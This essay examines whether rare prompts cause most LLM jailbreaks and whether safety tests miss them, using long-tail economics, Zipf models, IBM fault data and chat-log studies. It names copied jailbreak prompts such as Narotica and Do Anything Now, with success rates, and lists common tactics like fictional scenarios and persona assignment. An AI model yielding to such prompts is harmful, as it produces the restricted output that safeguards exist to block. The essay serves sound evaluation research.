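# Do rare prompts account for most successful jailbreaks, and do safety tests miss them?

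## The long-tail argument and what it claims about jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make an AI language model produce output it was trained to refuse. Before a model's release, developers and outside testers look for such prompts and report how often the model fails. The long-tail argument holds that people send models an enormous variety of rare prompts, that these account for most successful jailbreaks, and that tests consisting of common prompts therefore understate the failure rate.

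The long-tail argument comes from retail. In *The Long Tail*, an October 2004 article in Wired, Chris Anderson argued that the internet had made obscure products worth selling, and that enough of them together make a market that rivals the hits. Anderson had to correct the article's most striking number, and much of the dispute over the article was about where to draw the line between common and rare.

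### What Anderson counted

Anderson, who edited Wired, began with the cost of retail space. A record shop had to sell about two copies of a CD a year to cover the rent on the half inch of shelf it took up, and a cinema had to draw some 1,500 people in two weeks to cover the rent on its screen. Those customers also had to live nearby, so a film with half a million potential fans across the country could still fail in every town. Shops therefore stocked hits, and anyone who judged demand by shop sales saw a demand for hits. An online store pays almost nothing to keep one more song in its database and sells to the whole country, so it can carry titles that sell a few copies a month.

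Buyers also need a way to find the obscure titles that cheap storage keeps available, and Anderson pointed to search and recommendations. Joe Simpson's mountaineering memoir *Touching the Void* was nearly out of print when Jon Krakauer's *Into Thin Air* became a bestseller. Amazon recommended Simpson's book to people who bought Krakauer's, and by 2004 Simpson's was outselling Krakauer's by more than two to one.

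The article's evidence mixed two measures, the number of titles that sell at all and the share of sales that comes from less popular titles. On the first, the head of Ecast, a digital jukebox company, told Anderson that 99% of the top 10,000 titles in any online media store would sell or rent at least once a month. Subscribers to Rhapsody, a streaming service with 735,000 tracks, played every one of its top 400,000 at least monthly. On the second, the article originally put more than half of Amazon's book sales outside its top 130,000 titles, roughly the number an average Barnes & Noble carried. Anderson corrected this to a quarter in a revised version, alongside 22% for Rhapsody and 20% for Netflix. In *The beginner's guide to critiquing the Long Tail*, Anderson (2007) blamed the error on an analysis that had undercounted the bestsellers.

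In the 2006 book, also called *The Long Tail*, the claim that obscure goods outsell hits became a forecast. Anderson (2006) conceded in *The Backlash, Chapter 1*, a reply to a critic, that the book gives no example of this happening. In his data, the tail held between 21% and 40% of the market, and he expected it to match the hits' share at Rhapsody within five years.

The tail's share depends on where the tail begins. Anderson defines the head as whatever the typical store of the largest physical retailer stocks, and the tail as everything else. A Wal-Mart carried about 39,000 songs, and only 22% of Rhapsody's business came from songs beyond those. If the tail instead began after Rhapsody's top 10,000 songs, it would account for more than half of the songs streamed.

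Economists and marketing scholars then disagreed about the data. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith, in *A Longer Tail?*, used a publisher's Amazon records to estimate that books ranked below 100,000 made up 36.7% of Amazon's sales in 2008, and concluded that the tail had grown longer since 2000. Elberse (2008), in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?*, found that the top 1% of Rhapsody's million tracks took 32% of all plays and the top 10% took 78%. In home video between 2000 and 2005, the number of titles selling only a few copies in a given week almost doubled, but the number selling none quadrupled. To some extent the two sides were describing the same facts in different units. Elberse noted that 1% of a million tracks is 10,000, which, converted to albums, equals the entire music stock of a typical Wal-Mart. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2010), in *Long Tails vs. Superstars*, later treated both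 effects as real and criticized the lack of consistent metrics among researchers.

Two points from that dispute matter for language models. First, Anderson was right to object to percentage cutoffs, which can make demand look more concentrated when it has spread out. Suppose a shop has 1,000 items and the top 100 make half the sales. It then adds 99,000 items, the top 100 fall to a quarter of sales, and the next 900 make another quarter. Half the sales now come from 1% of products instead of 10%, even though the top 100 have a smaller share. Second, extrapolation can overstate the tail. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had earlier fitted a single straight line to the logarithms of sales and sales rank. On the 2008 data, that method would have put the tail at 82.57% of sales, more than twice their better estimate, because sales of the most obscure books fall faster than the line does.

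### Jailbreaks, red-teaming and attack success rates

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about detective novels and has trained it never to name the murderer. The chatbot refuses when a reader asks outright, but when another reader asks for a quiz on the plot with an answer key, it names the butler in the key. The quiz request is a jailbreak, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Jailbreaks of real models work the same way, but the restricted output is something like instructions for fraud or weapons.

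Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail, by hand or with another model, to find its weaknesses. The publisher might pay people to try to get the chatbot to spoil 100 novels. The judge is the person or model that decides whether each answer gives the ending away, which can be hard to tell when the chatbot drops a heavy hint or names the wrong character. The attack success rate is the share of the 100 novels that the testers got the chatbot to spoil.

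Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate is the share of goals met, not the share of prompts that work, and that it depends on how many attempts each goal gets. Say the testers try ten wordings on each of 100 novels, and 40 of the 1,000 prompts, or 4%, succeed. The attack success rate is 40% if the successes fall on 40 different novels, but 4% if they all fall on the same four.

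Published comparisons of jailbreaking methods can be misleading when one method gets more attempts than another. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded 89% of the time on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, compared with 31% for an older method. But Chouldechova and colleagues show that the new method drew 392 answers per request and kept the most promising one, while the older method got a single answer.

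Judges also make mistakes, which distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the measured failure rate is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

### Four premises

A language model is like a shop with no shelves. It accepts any prompt, and an odd one costs about as much to answer as an ordinary one. The shelf space is on the testers' side, since they can write, run and grade only so many prompts. The harmful answers that correspond to Anderson's tail are the ones people get from prompts that no test contains. Put that way, the claim about jailbreaks needs four things to be true:

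1. A large share of the prompts that people send, or that attackers send, is rare.
2. Rare prompts make the model fail at least as often as common ones do.
3. Testers draw mainly on common prompts.
4. The failure rate they report is therefore lower than the real one.

Researchers can test each of these separately, and each could be true while another is false.

The share of prompts that are rare depends on whose prompts are counted. The traffic distribution describes how often each kind of prompt reaches a deployed model from all users, while the attack distribution covers only prompts from people trying to jailbreak it. The two may have different shapes. For example, ordinary users may ask for many different things while attackers all paste the same text from a forum. Researchers can check some of this in chat logs.

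The size of the tail depends just as much on what counts as one kind of prompt. If prompts are counted by exact wording, most long ones are unique and nearly everything is tail, but if they are sorted into a dozen broad topics, nearly everything is head. Anderson's complaint about percentages applies more strongly here than it did to Amazon, because a catalogue is finite and the set of possible prompts is open-ended. "The rarest 90% of prompts" has no meaning until someone specifies which prompts are being counted. Below, the head is the few most frequent kinds of prompt and the tail is the many infrequent ones, always under a stated rule for what makes a kind.

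The premise about failure has no equivalent in retail, where every sale counts and Anderson could fairly write that online a hit and a miss stand "on equal economic footing". A rare prompt adds to the harm only if the model fails on it. If the model fails on rare prompts half as often as on common ones, rare prompts would have to make up two thirds of all prompts to produce half of the harmful answers. The model might also fail on rare prompts more often, if safety training covers unusual wording badly, and then they could produce most of the harmful answers even as a minority of prompts.

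The conclusion that reported rates understate real failures also assumes that readers treat a test's result as an estimate for all prompts and that the judge's errors do not inflate that result.

### What "most jailbreaks" can mean

Anderson's two kinds of count have close relatives here, and there is a further quantity that shopkeepers never had to worry about.

"Most jailbreaks" can mean most of the distinct prompts that have ever worked. This is like counting how many songs get played at least once, and rare prompts tend to make up a large share of the count because there are so many different ones. The phrase can also mean most of the harmful answers a model gives in use, where a jailbreak that works 10,000 times counts 10,000 times. This measure is like market share, and it is the one that matters for the total harm a model does. Or the speaker may mean the chance that at least one prompt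 works, which matters to an attacker who needs a dangerous answer only once.

The three measures can differ widely. Suppose a model receives a million prompts in a day. Ten common prompts account for 900,000 of them, and one in 10,000 of the answers to these is harmful. That gives about 90 harmful answers from at most ten distinct prompts. The other 100,000 prompts each arrive once and produce harmful answers at twice that rate, which gives about 20 harmful answers from 20 distinct prompts. Rare prompts then make up about two thirds of the distinct prompts that worked but less than a fifth of the harmful answers, and at least one rare prompt is almost certain to work that day. The claim that most jailbreaks come from rare prompts is therefore true of distinct prompts but false of harmful answers.

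*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines several related quantities, starting with the per-prompt failure probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt is harmful. It then uses this to define the share of prompts whose probability exceeds some threshold, the highest probability among a given number of prompts, and the "aggregate risk", which is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of those prompts is sampled once. With enough prompts, the aggregate risk can be high even when every single probability is low. None of these quantities is the share of harmful answers that come from rare prompts, so even careful measurements of all of them can leave open whether rare prompts account for most successful jailbreaks.

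### Whether testers really use common prompts

The premise about testers is the weakest of the four, because many red-team sets contain prompts chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model from April 2026, lists separate evaluations with "Challenging Prompts" and "Representative Prompts". OpenAI writes that it built its Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations from real use, around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and that error rates on them are "not representative of average production traffic". A reader who took those error rates for the everyday failure rate would think the model worse than it is, which is the opposite of what the long-tail argument predicts.

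Badly chosen prompts can inflate a rate too. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a large jailbreak comparison. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. A model that properly answers such questions is still scored as unsafe. Much red-teaming aims to find examples of failures for developers to fix, rather than to estimate a rate.

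Some developers' tests sample ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays real past conversations to a new model and audits its next response. The method is meant for use alongside traditional evaluations.

The premise may still be partly right, though, because hard prompts are not the same as rare ones. A test set built from past failures covers the kinds of prompt that have already made a model fail. It can be far harder than average traffic and still contain no prompts of a kind that testers haven't thought of. A more defensible premise would be that testers draw mainly on prompts they already know about. But we can't infer from it whether tests overstate or understate the risk, because the same test can exaggerate how often ordinary users see a harmful answer and also miss a prompt that an attacker later finds.

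## When rare prompts can outweigh common ones

A model's overall failure rate is an average over all the kinds of prompt it receives, with common kinds counting for more. Suppose there are n kinds. Kind i makes up a share qᵢ of all prompts, and a share pᵢ of the model's answers to it are harmful. The overall failure rate F is then

F = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Each term is the share of all answers that are harmful and come from that kind of prompt. A kind of prompt can add a lot to the total because people send it often or because the model fails on it often. A prompt that nobody sends adds nothing, even if it would work every time.

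The q's can come from either the traffic distribution or the attack distribution. In both cases, every harmful answer counts once, whether it is an insult or a recipe for a poison. Multiplying each term by the harm that one such answer does accounts for severity, and the reasoning below then applies to harm instead of failures.

### The condition on the tail

Now sort the kinds into a head and a tail. Let t be the tail's share of prompts, h the failure rate across head prompts, and r the failure rate across tail prompts. The long sum shrinks to two terms:

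F = (1 − t)h + tr

The tail causes more than half of the failures when tr is larger than (1 − t)h. Dividing both by th gives the condition

r/h > (1 − t)/t

If rare prompts are 10% of the total, they cause most failures only if the model fails on them more than nine times as often as on common ones. If they are 40%, it has to fail on them more than 1.5 times as often, and if they are 80%, more than a quarter as often. So showing that rare prompts are numerous and that the model fails on them at least as often as on common ones isn't enough for the long-tail argument. If rare prompts are 40% of the total and the model fails on both kinds at the same rate, rare prompts cause only 40% of the failures.

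Suppose common prompts make up 60% of traffic and produce harmful answers 0.01% of the time, while rare prompts together make up the other 40% and produce harmful answers 0.1% of the time. Common prompts contribute 0.006 percentage points to the overall failure rate and rare prompts contribute 0.04, for a total of 0.046%. Rare prompts therefore cause 87% of the harmful answers. A test that used only common prompts would measure a rate of about 0.01%, give or take sampling error, and would understate the true rate by a factor of about 4.6.

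The failure rates in that example are invented, but the traffic split resembles that of a real production system. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025), a paper on saving money by reusing stored answers, reports that writing code and looking up programming documentation make up 60% of the system's traffic. Chat, finance, law, medicine and other specialized subjects make up the remaining 40%.

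If the failure rates are swapped, so that the model fails on 0.1% of head prompts and 0.01% of tail prompts, the overall rate is 0.064%. The tail then causes about 6% of the failures, and a head-only test overstates the true rate by a little more than half. The traffic is identical in both versions, so we can't tell whether rare prompts cause most failures from what people send to a model unless we also know how often each kind of prompt fails.

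The long-tail argument claims that rare prompts cause most failures and that testing only common prompts understates the failure rate. Either claim can be true without the other. Testing only common prompts understates the rate whenever the model fails more often on rare prompts, however small their share. For example, if rare prompts together make up 10% of all prompts and the model fails on them five times as often, they cause only 36% of failures, yet the true failure rate is 1.4 times the measured one. If they make up 80% of prompts and the model fails on them half as often, they cause two thirds of failures, but the test overstates the rate, since the true rate is only 0.6 times the measured one.

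### How steeply frequency falls

The size of the tail depends on how quickly frequency drops from the most common kind of prompt to the rarer ones. The usual starting point is Zipf's law, which the linguist George Zipf described for words. Under this law, the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" appears 69,971 times and "of" 36,411 times. The third most common word, "and", appears 28,852 times, somewhat more than the law predicts.

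In its general form, the law makes the frequency of the item at rank k proportional to 1/kˢ. The exponent s sets how steep the drop is, and for words it is close to 1. If prompts come in a million kinds and follow such a law, and the head is the top thousand, a modest change in the exponent moves most of the traffic from the tail to the head:

| Exponent | Head's share of prompts | Tail's share of prompts | Ratio of tail to head failure rates above which the tail causes most failures |
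|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21% | 79% | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 52% | 48% | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 82% | 18% | 4.6 |

At an exponent of 0.8, rare prompts cause most failures even if the model fails on them only a third as often as on common ones. At 1.2, the model has to fail on rare prompts nearly five times as often as on common ones for them to cause most failures.

When the exponent is below 1, groups of rarer prompts can outweigh groups of more common ones. For example, there are ten times as many kinds ranked 1,001 to 10,000 as kinds ranked 101 to 1,000. At an exponent of 1, the rarer kinds are on average a tenth as common, so the two groups account for the same number of prompts. At 0.8, average frequency falls by a factor of only 6.3 from one group to the next, so each group accounts for about 1.6 times as many prompts as the one before it. At 1.2, it falls by a factor of 16, so each group accounts for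 about 0.6 times as many.

This matters because nobody knows how many kinds of prompt there are. If the million kinds become a billion, the share of the top thousand drops from 21% to 5% at an exponent of 0.8, and from 52% to 35% at 1.0. At 1.2 it drops only from 82% to 79%, and it would stay above 77% however many more kinds there were. The share has a minimum like this for any exponent above 1, but at 1 or below it approaches zero as more and more rare kinds are counted.

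So far the model has used one failure rate for the head and another for the tail. A more realistic assumption is that failures become gradually more likely as prompts become rarer. If the failure rate grows by a factor of 2.5 with every tenfold increase in rank, it is roughly proportional to k to the power 0.4, where k is the rank. With a Zipf exponent of 1.2 for traffic, failures then follow a Zipf law with exponent 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. The top thousand kinds of prompt make up 82% of traffic but cause only 21% of failures. A fairly gentle link between rarity and failure can therefore put most failures in the tail even when most traffic is in the head. If the failure rate instead fell as rank increased, the head's share of failures would be even larger than its share of traffic.

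There is little evidence on the real exponent. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching* gives a value of about 1.2 for questions about code and documentation, and describes conversational queries as spread evenly, with little repetition. But the paper also puts 45% of traffic in the top 10% of queries, which is inconsistent with an exponent of 1.2. With a thousand kinds of query, that exponent would put about 83% of traffic in the top 10%. A share of 45% corresponds to an exponent of about 0.7, on the other side of the dividing line. An even spread would mean an exponent of zero, with no query more common than the rest.

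Prompts may not follow a Zipf law. Even word counts depart from it at the very common and very rare ends, and sales of Amazon's most obscure books fell faster than a straight-line fit predicted. The formula helps show what would have to be true for rare prompts to outweigh common ones, but a curve fitted to common prompts is weak evidence about how many people send rare ones.

### What counts as one kind

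All of this assumes that someone has already sorted the prompts into kinds. The choice of sorting rule can determine whether rare kinds account for most successful jailbreaks, even before anyone measures a failure.

Readers might trick the chatbot that must never name the murderer 1,000 times in a month, always in different words. If each exact wording is a kind, every kind occurs once, and rare prompts cause 100% of the failures. If each tactic is a kind, 700 readers may have asked for a quiz with an answer key and 200 for a confession letter in the murderer's voice, while the last 100 used 60 other tricks. Two tactics then cause 90% of the failures. If each novel is a kind, the same 1,000 prompts may be spread over 400 books, which puts many of the failures back in the tail. The choice of rule changes how the failures are divided between head and tail, but not the overall failure rate F,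 because merging two kinds only adds their terms together.

If each exact wording counts as a separate prompt, rare prompts will automatically account for most successful jailbreaks. That result is uninformative, because nearly all long harmless prompts would count as rare too.

Studies of caching give some idea of how often prompts repeat when those with similar meanings count as the same. A semantic cache stores a model's answers and reuses one when a new query is close enough in meaning to an old one. *SCALM* (2024) compared all the queries in two collections of real chatbot conversations, MOSS and LMSYS, and found that 4.5% of the queries in MOSS and 7.5% of those in LMSYS could have been answered with the response to a similar query. The rest, more than 90% of each collection, had no such match and so still count as rare.

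Individual users repeat themselves more. In *MeanCache* (2024), 20 people who had used ChatGPT for 332 days on average ran a script over their own histories, which together held more than 27,000 queries. On average, 31% of a person's queries closely resembled an earlier one by the same person. That is several times the share in *SCALM*, even though queries from different people could not count as matches. The two studies covered different people and tested similarity differently. *MeanCache* also left out queries of more than 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Such long queries are probably the least likely to repeat, and many jailbreaks are long.

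Sorting by topic gives nearly the opposite result. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), the paper that introduced the LMSYS collection, took prompts from 100,000 English conversations and used an algorithm to sort them into 20 clusters. Most of the questions were about coding and software, which took up five clusters. Three others contained unsafe topics. With only 20 topics, almost all of the collection is head, whereas more than 90% of it is tail if a kind is defined as a set of queries that one answer could serve. The researchers chose the number 20, and they warn that their sample may not match the topics people ask about elsewhere.

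The production system described earlier shows the same shift within a single set of figures. Its tail is 40% of traffic when defined by topic, but about two thirds when defined as every query that didn't match a stored answer. The second figure is larger because only about half of the queries in the two head topics matched a stored answer, and only about a tenth of those in the other topics did.

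Published datasets can also hide how common some prompts were if duplicates were deleted before release. Chatbot Arena is a website where people send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) set out to measure how often its prompts repeat, but could not use any of the datasets the site had released because the site had deleted the duplicates. It instead used 197,217 single-turn conversations that the model developer Cohere had received from the site. Collections of jailbreaks have the same problem if they list each prompt once, because a prompt that 10,000 people pasted from a forum looks as common as one that a single person tried.

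Grouping jailbreaks by tactic rather than wording should put more of them in the most common groups, but those groups may still not hold a large share. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to extract tactics from real conversations with chatbots and clustered the results. Role play, coded language and fictional characters were among the most common themes, but the top tactics were only a small fraction of all the attack strategies it found. This is evidence against the idea that thousands of jailbreaks rely on the same handful of tricks, although finer clustering always makes the top clusters look smaller.

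Classifying prompts by tactic is also difficult because one jailbreak can combine several tactics. *WildTeaming at Scale* maps which of its 15 largest clusters occur together. A prompt that uses both role play and coded language might belong to two common kinds or to one rare combination. The sum at the start of this section works only if each prompt belongs to exactly one kind, so a rule based on tactics also has to cover combinations. If every combination is its own kind, a short list of common tactics can produce a very long tail. For example, 15 tactics that people could freely combine would give 32,767 possible kinds.

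Some rules for grouping prompts are more useful than others for judging a test, though none is correct in itself. Developers want to know whether they can use the prompts they tried to predict how the model will respond to the ones they didn't. That suggests putting prompts in the same kind when the model's failure rate on one is a good guide to its failure rate on the others. If the detective chatbot gives in to quiz requests about Agatha Christie and Dorothy Sayers at the same rate, a tester can treat quiz requests as one kind. But if it resists them in English and gives in to them in Welsh, they are at least two kinds, and an English-only test misses one.

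Researchers should also set the grouping rule before they look at which prompts fail. Otherwise, anyone could make rare prompts look responsible by splitting the quiz requests by novel, or make common ones look responsible by lumping the 60 other tricks together as "miscellaneous". The claim that rare prompts cause most jailbreaks is meaningful only once someone has stated the grouping rule and the cutoff for "rare".

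### A precedent in IBM's software

Software engineers faced a similar question in the 1980s. Ed Adams of IBM wanted to know whether customers should install every available fix or wait until a fault caused them trouble, since fixes took effort to install and sometimes introduced new faults. For *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), he examined several years of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used products and traced each failure to its origin.

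Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, reprinted the data in eight classes, from faults that a typical user would run into once in 5,000 years to faults that caused a failure about every 19 months. Averaged over the nine products, the classes look like this:

| Years of use between failures | Share of distinct faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
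| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest classes contain 61.6% of the faults but cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two most common contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) had concluded from Adams's data that a company could remove more than 60% of the errors and reduce the failure rate by less than 3%.

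The last column can be calculated from the other two by dividing each class's share of faults by its years between failures, then scaling the results to add up to 100%. This applies the sum from the start of the section to software. From each class to the next rarer one, the failure rate of a single fault falls by a factor of about 3.2, while the number of faults grows by a factor of 2.5 at most, so each rarer class adds less to the total failure rate. In Zipf's terms, IBM's faults were on the steep side of the dividing line. The pattern was also stable, with the rarest class containing between 31% and 34% of the faults in all nine products.

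Cobb and Mills concluded that testers should draw tests at random from expected use instead of trying to cover every path through the program. They estimated this would be about 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures. They had a stake in the result because they were promoting a development method built on such testing, but the table supports the direction of their argument.

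Adams's IBM data show that software can have many rare faults while a few common ones cause most of the trouble. Similarly, a count of the different jailbreaks that have ever worked isn't enough to conclude that rare ones do most of the harm. But the IBM data don't show that jailbreaks follow the same pattern as software faults.

Mills and colleagues point out that conventional software is deterministic, so the same starting conditions and inputs reproduce the same failure. A fault is therefore rare only because users seldom trigger it. A language model can give a harmful answer to a prompt on one try and refuse on the next, so a failure can also be rare because the model seldom gets a common prompt wrong. Each of Adams's rates combines how often the trigger occurs with how often it causes a failure, like the term qᵢpᵢ in the sum. The long-tail argument depends on whether unusual inputs are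 more likely to cause failures than ordinary ones, which can't be determined from these rates.

IBM's customers were also trying to get their work done, not to crash the program. A fault that turned up once in 5,000 years of ordinary use was nearly harmless to them. An attacker who learned of it could trigger it every day, which would move it from the top row of the table to below the bottom row.

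Software engineers face a similar counting problem. They count faults by counting the changes they make to the code, so if they change five places to stop one failure, they count five faults. For this reason, Cobb and Mills regard failures as precise and errors as imprecise. Still, engineers can at least count definite code changes, whereas safety training changes a model's behavior on many prompts at once and leaves no comparable list of separate repairs.

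Later work warns that the number of faults testers find can be misleading. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, connect Adams's result to data from two releases of another large commercial system, divided into hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in use. Fenton and Neil suggest that testers may have examined those modules thoroughly and removed their faults, while modules with few reported faults may have had little testing. They had no data on testing effort to check this, and they don't claim the result holds for other systems. Red-teaming results are ambiguous in the same way, because a long list of jailbreaks in one category may mean that the model is weak there or that the red-teamers spent their time there.

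## How common and rare jailbreaks are distributed in real conversations

Chat logs are the most direct evidence of how often people send each kind of jailbreak. AI companies keep most of their logs private, so researchers rely on a few public collections, especially *WildChat*. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, one running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree that the researchers could publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the project collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. They contain about 2.6 million turns, each made up of one user message and the model's answer.

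About 53% of the turns are in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian, and the other 22% cover dozens more languages. In a sample of English conversations, 62% opened with a request for help with writing, 14% with a request for analysis or an explanation, and only 7% with a coding question. The models are several generations old, so their failure rates don't describe current models. The log is still a useful record of what people typed, but it comes from an anonymous service. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *JailbreakHunter* that such services typically see more jailbreak attempts than commercial ones.

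### Seven copied prompts

Many of the jailbreaks in WildChat are exact copies of text circulating online. Zhao and colleagues counted how often each of the seven most prominent appeared and how many users sent it. They counted a use as successful if either of two automated filters, OpenAI's Moderation tool or an open-source program called Detoxify, flagged the chatbot's answer as toxic. The last column of the table below is the number of uses multiplied by the success rate.

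| Prompt | Uses | Users | Success rate | Flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 61.82% | 2,413 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 15.83% | 370 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68.34% | 1,151 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 65.91% | 582 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 60.78% | 248 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38.42% | 137 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71.16% | 195 |

The seven prompts were used 9,845 times in total and produced about 5,100 flagged answers, 47% of them from Narotica alone. The distribution therefore does have a head of heavily reused prompts. People sent Narotica nearly 4,000 times, and long prompts almost never repeat word for word by accident.

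Frequency also falls quickly down the list. A Zipf curve fitted to the seven counts has an exponent of about 1.4, above the dividing line of 1. If all other copied jailbreaks followed the same curve, these seven would account for about two thirds of all uses of copied jailbreaks, no matter how many others existed. But seven prompts that researchers chose for their prominence are a poor basis for a curve, and the curve would describe only copied text.

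Which prompt is the most common depends on whether we count uses or users. Narotica had the most uses, but Do Anything Now (DAN) had two and a half times as many users. Narotica users sent it about 18 times on average, while DAN users sent theirs about four times. The 211 addresses that sent Narotica are 0.1% of all addresses in the log. A prompt can therefore be among the most common jailbreaks because a small group keeps using it, even if most attackers never use it.

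DAN's low success rate has at least two possible explanations. DAN was famous, so OpenAI may have trained its models to resist it. The toxicity filters may also have missed some of its successes. These filters are good at catching sexually explicit stories, which Narotica asks for. DAN is a general-purpose prompt that tells the model to act as an AI without rules, so its successes can include calmly worded answers to dangerous questions, which may not look toxic.

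### The other flagged answers

Across the whole log, at least one filter flagged 6.58% of the chatbots' answers, or about 174,000. The seven copied prompts account for only about 3% of them, which seems to strongly support the long-tail argument.

Much of that remainder probably involved no jailbreak. Of the user messages that Moderation flagged, 88.51% were sexual, and a plain request for an erotic story is not a jailbreak, even if the chatbot writes one. In April and May 2023, the filters flagged a larger share of answers than of user messages, so the chatbots often gave flagged answers to messages that looked harmless. That changed after OpenAI updated its models in late June 2023, and the share of flagged answers kept falling.

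The remainder also includes copied jailbreaks outside the top seven, and perhaps lightly edited versions of those seven. Both are closer to the common prompts than to the rare ones.

The units may also differ, because Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether one use of a jailbreak is one turn or a whole conversation. A prompt like Narotica sets rules for the rest of the conversation, so a single use could lead to many flagged answers. If every successful use led to ten flagged answers, the seven prompts would account for about 29% of the total instead of 3%.

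So we can't tell from WildChat whether rare wordings produced most of the successful jailbreaks. About 169,000 flagged answers did not come from the seven famous prompts. If only 3% of those answers came from jailbreaks that a single person wrote and used, one-off jailbreaks would have produced as many flagged answers as those seven prompts combined.

Jin and colleagues argue that malicious users often keep a working jailbreak private, because developers patch the ones that become public. If they are right, counts of copied prompts systematically miss some of the rare jailbreaks that work. Their tool helps researchers look for these private jailbreaks in logs, partly by comparing conversations with 666 published ones.

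In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) tried to count every jailbreak in 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including WildChat, LMSYS and the records of two public red-teaming events. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's side and the model's side scored as toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's side did. They found 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures. But their definition doesn't take into account what the user was trying to do, so it has the same weakness as the count of flagged answers. Their count includes plain requests for explicit stories and leaves out jailbreaks written in polite language.

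Creo and colleagues also report that no power law (the family of curves to which Zipf's law belongs) described the complexity of the conversations they studied, which they measured using features such as length, vocabulary and readability. This doesn't rule out a long tail of rare jailbreaks, because they didn't measure how often each kind of jailbreak occurred. The conversations they classed as jailbreaks were about as complex as ordinary ones, as we'd expect if many of them were ordinary requests.

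### Tactics instead of exact wording

*WildTeaming at Scale* states that the top tactics are only a small fraction of the total, and its appendix gives the figures. How the researchers selected their prompts affects how to interpret those figures.

The researchers started with single-turn conversations from LMSYS and WildChat in which Moderation had flagged the prompt or the answer. To remove plain requests, they ran each prompt on Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the prompt only if a second program judged the new answer harmful. This left 16,854 prompts. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics, then asked GPT-4 to identify every tactic in every prompt, including any not on the list. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances, or about six per prompt, and a clustering program grouped tactics with similar definitions into 5,688 clusters.

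The largest cluster, "specific detailed instructions", holds 5.9% of tactic instances, and the second largest, "fictional justifications", holds 5.3%. The third holds only 2.0%, and the twentieth 0.3%. The top 20 together hold about 26%, so by this count most instances fall outside them. The remaining clusters average about 14 instances each, while the largest cluster has roughly 6,200. Since none of the remaining clusters can be larger than the twentieth, it would take at least 80 clusters to cover half of all instances.

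The main text of *WildTeaming at Scale* has another list, with 15 broader tactics. "Fictitious scenario" is the most common, at 15.5%, followed by assigning the model a personality (8.8%) and demanding that it comply (8.2%). Together, the 15 make up about 77%. The paper doesn't specify what the percentages are shares of, but if both lists refer to all 105,438 instances, the most common tactics account for either 26% or 77% of them, depending on the list. For example, the clustering program separated "fictional justifications" from "creation of an alternate universe disregarding real world constraints", though a person might well have called both fictitious scenarios.

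Even with the narrow clusters, counting prompts gives a different result from counting tactics. The average prompt contains about six tactics. If prompts combined tactics at random, about 85% would contain at least one tactic from the top 20, but only about one in 4,000 would consist entirely of them. Real prompts don't combine tactics at random, but the researchers found that tactics from small clusters often appear alongside dominant ones. Nearly every jailbreak may therefore include both a common tactic and an unusual one. Whether the common or the unusual tactics matter for safety depends on which of them make the model fail.

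The two logs also overlap little. The researchers found 2,526 clusters of tactics in LMSYS and 3,903 in WildChat, but only 5,688 in the two combined. If the clusters are comparable, just 741 appear in both, so a tester who read every LMSYS jailbreak would have missed about four fifths of the tactics in WildChat. The missed tactics are probably the rarest, though, so they would make up a much smaller share of uses.

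Several steps in the method push the results toward one side or the other:

- GPT-4's instructions told it to be exhaustive, which encourages it to list minor variations as new tactics and makes the tail longer.
- The paper describes merging duplicate tactics but not removing duplicate prompts. If copies of Narotica stayed in, each one added to the count for the same few tactics, which makes the head larger.
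- The flagging step favors sexual content and misses jailbreaks whose wording and answers both look innocent.
- The single-turn rule leaves out attacks that build up over several messages, and about 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn.
- The test on Tulu2-7B keeps prompts that work on a weak model. A prompt that worked on GPT-4 but happened to fail on Tulu2-7B would drop out.

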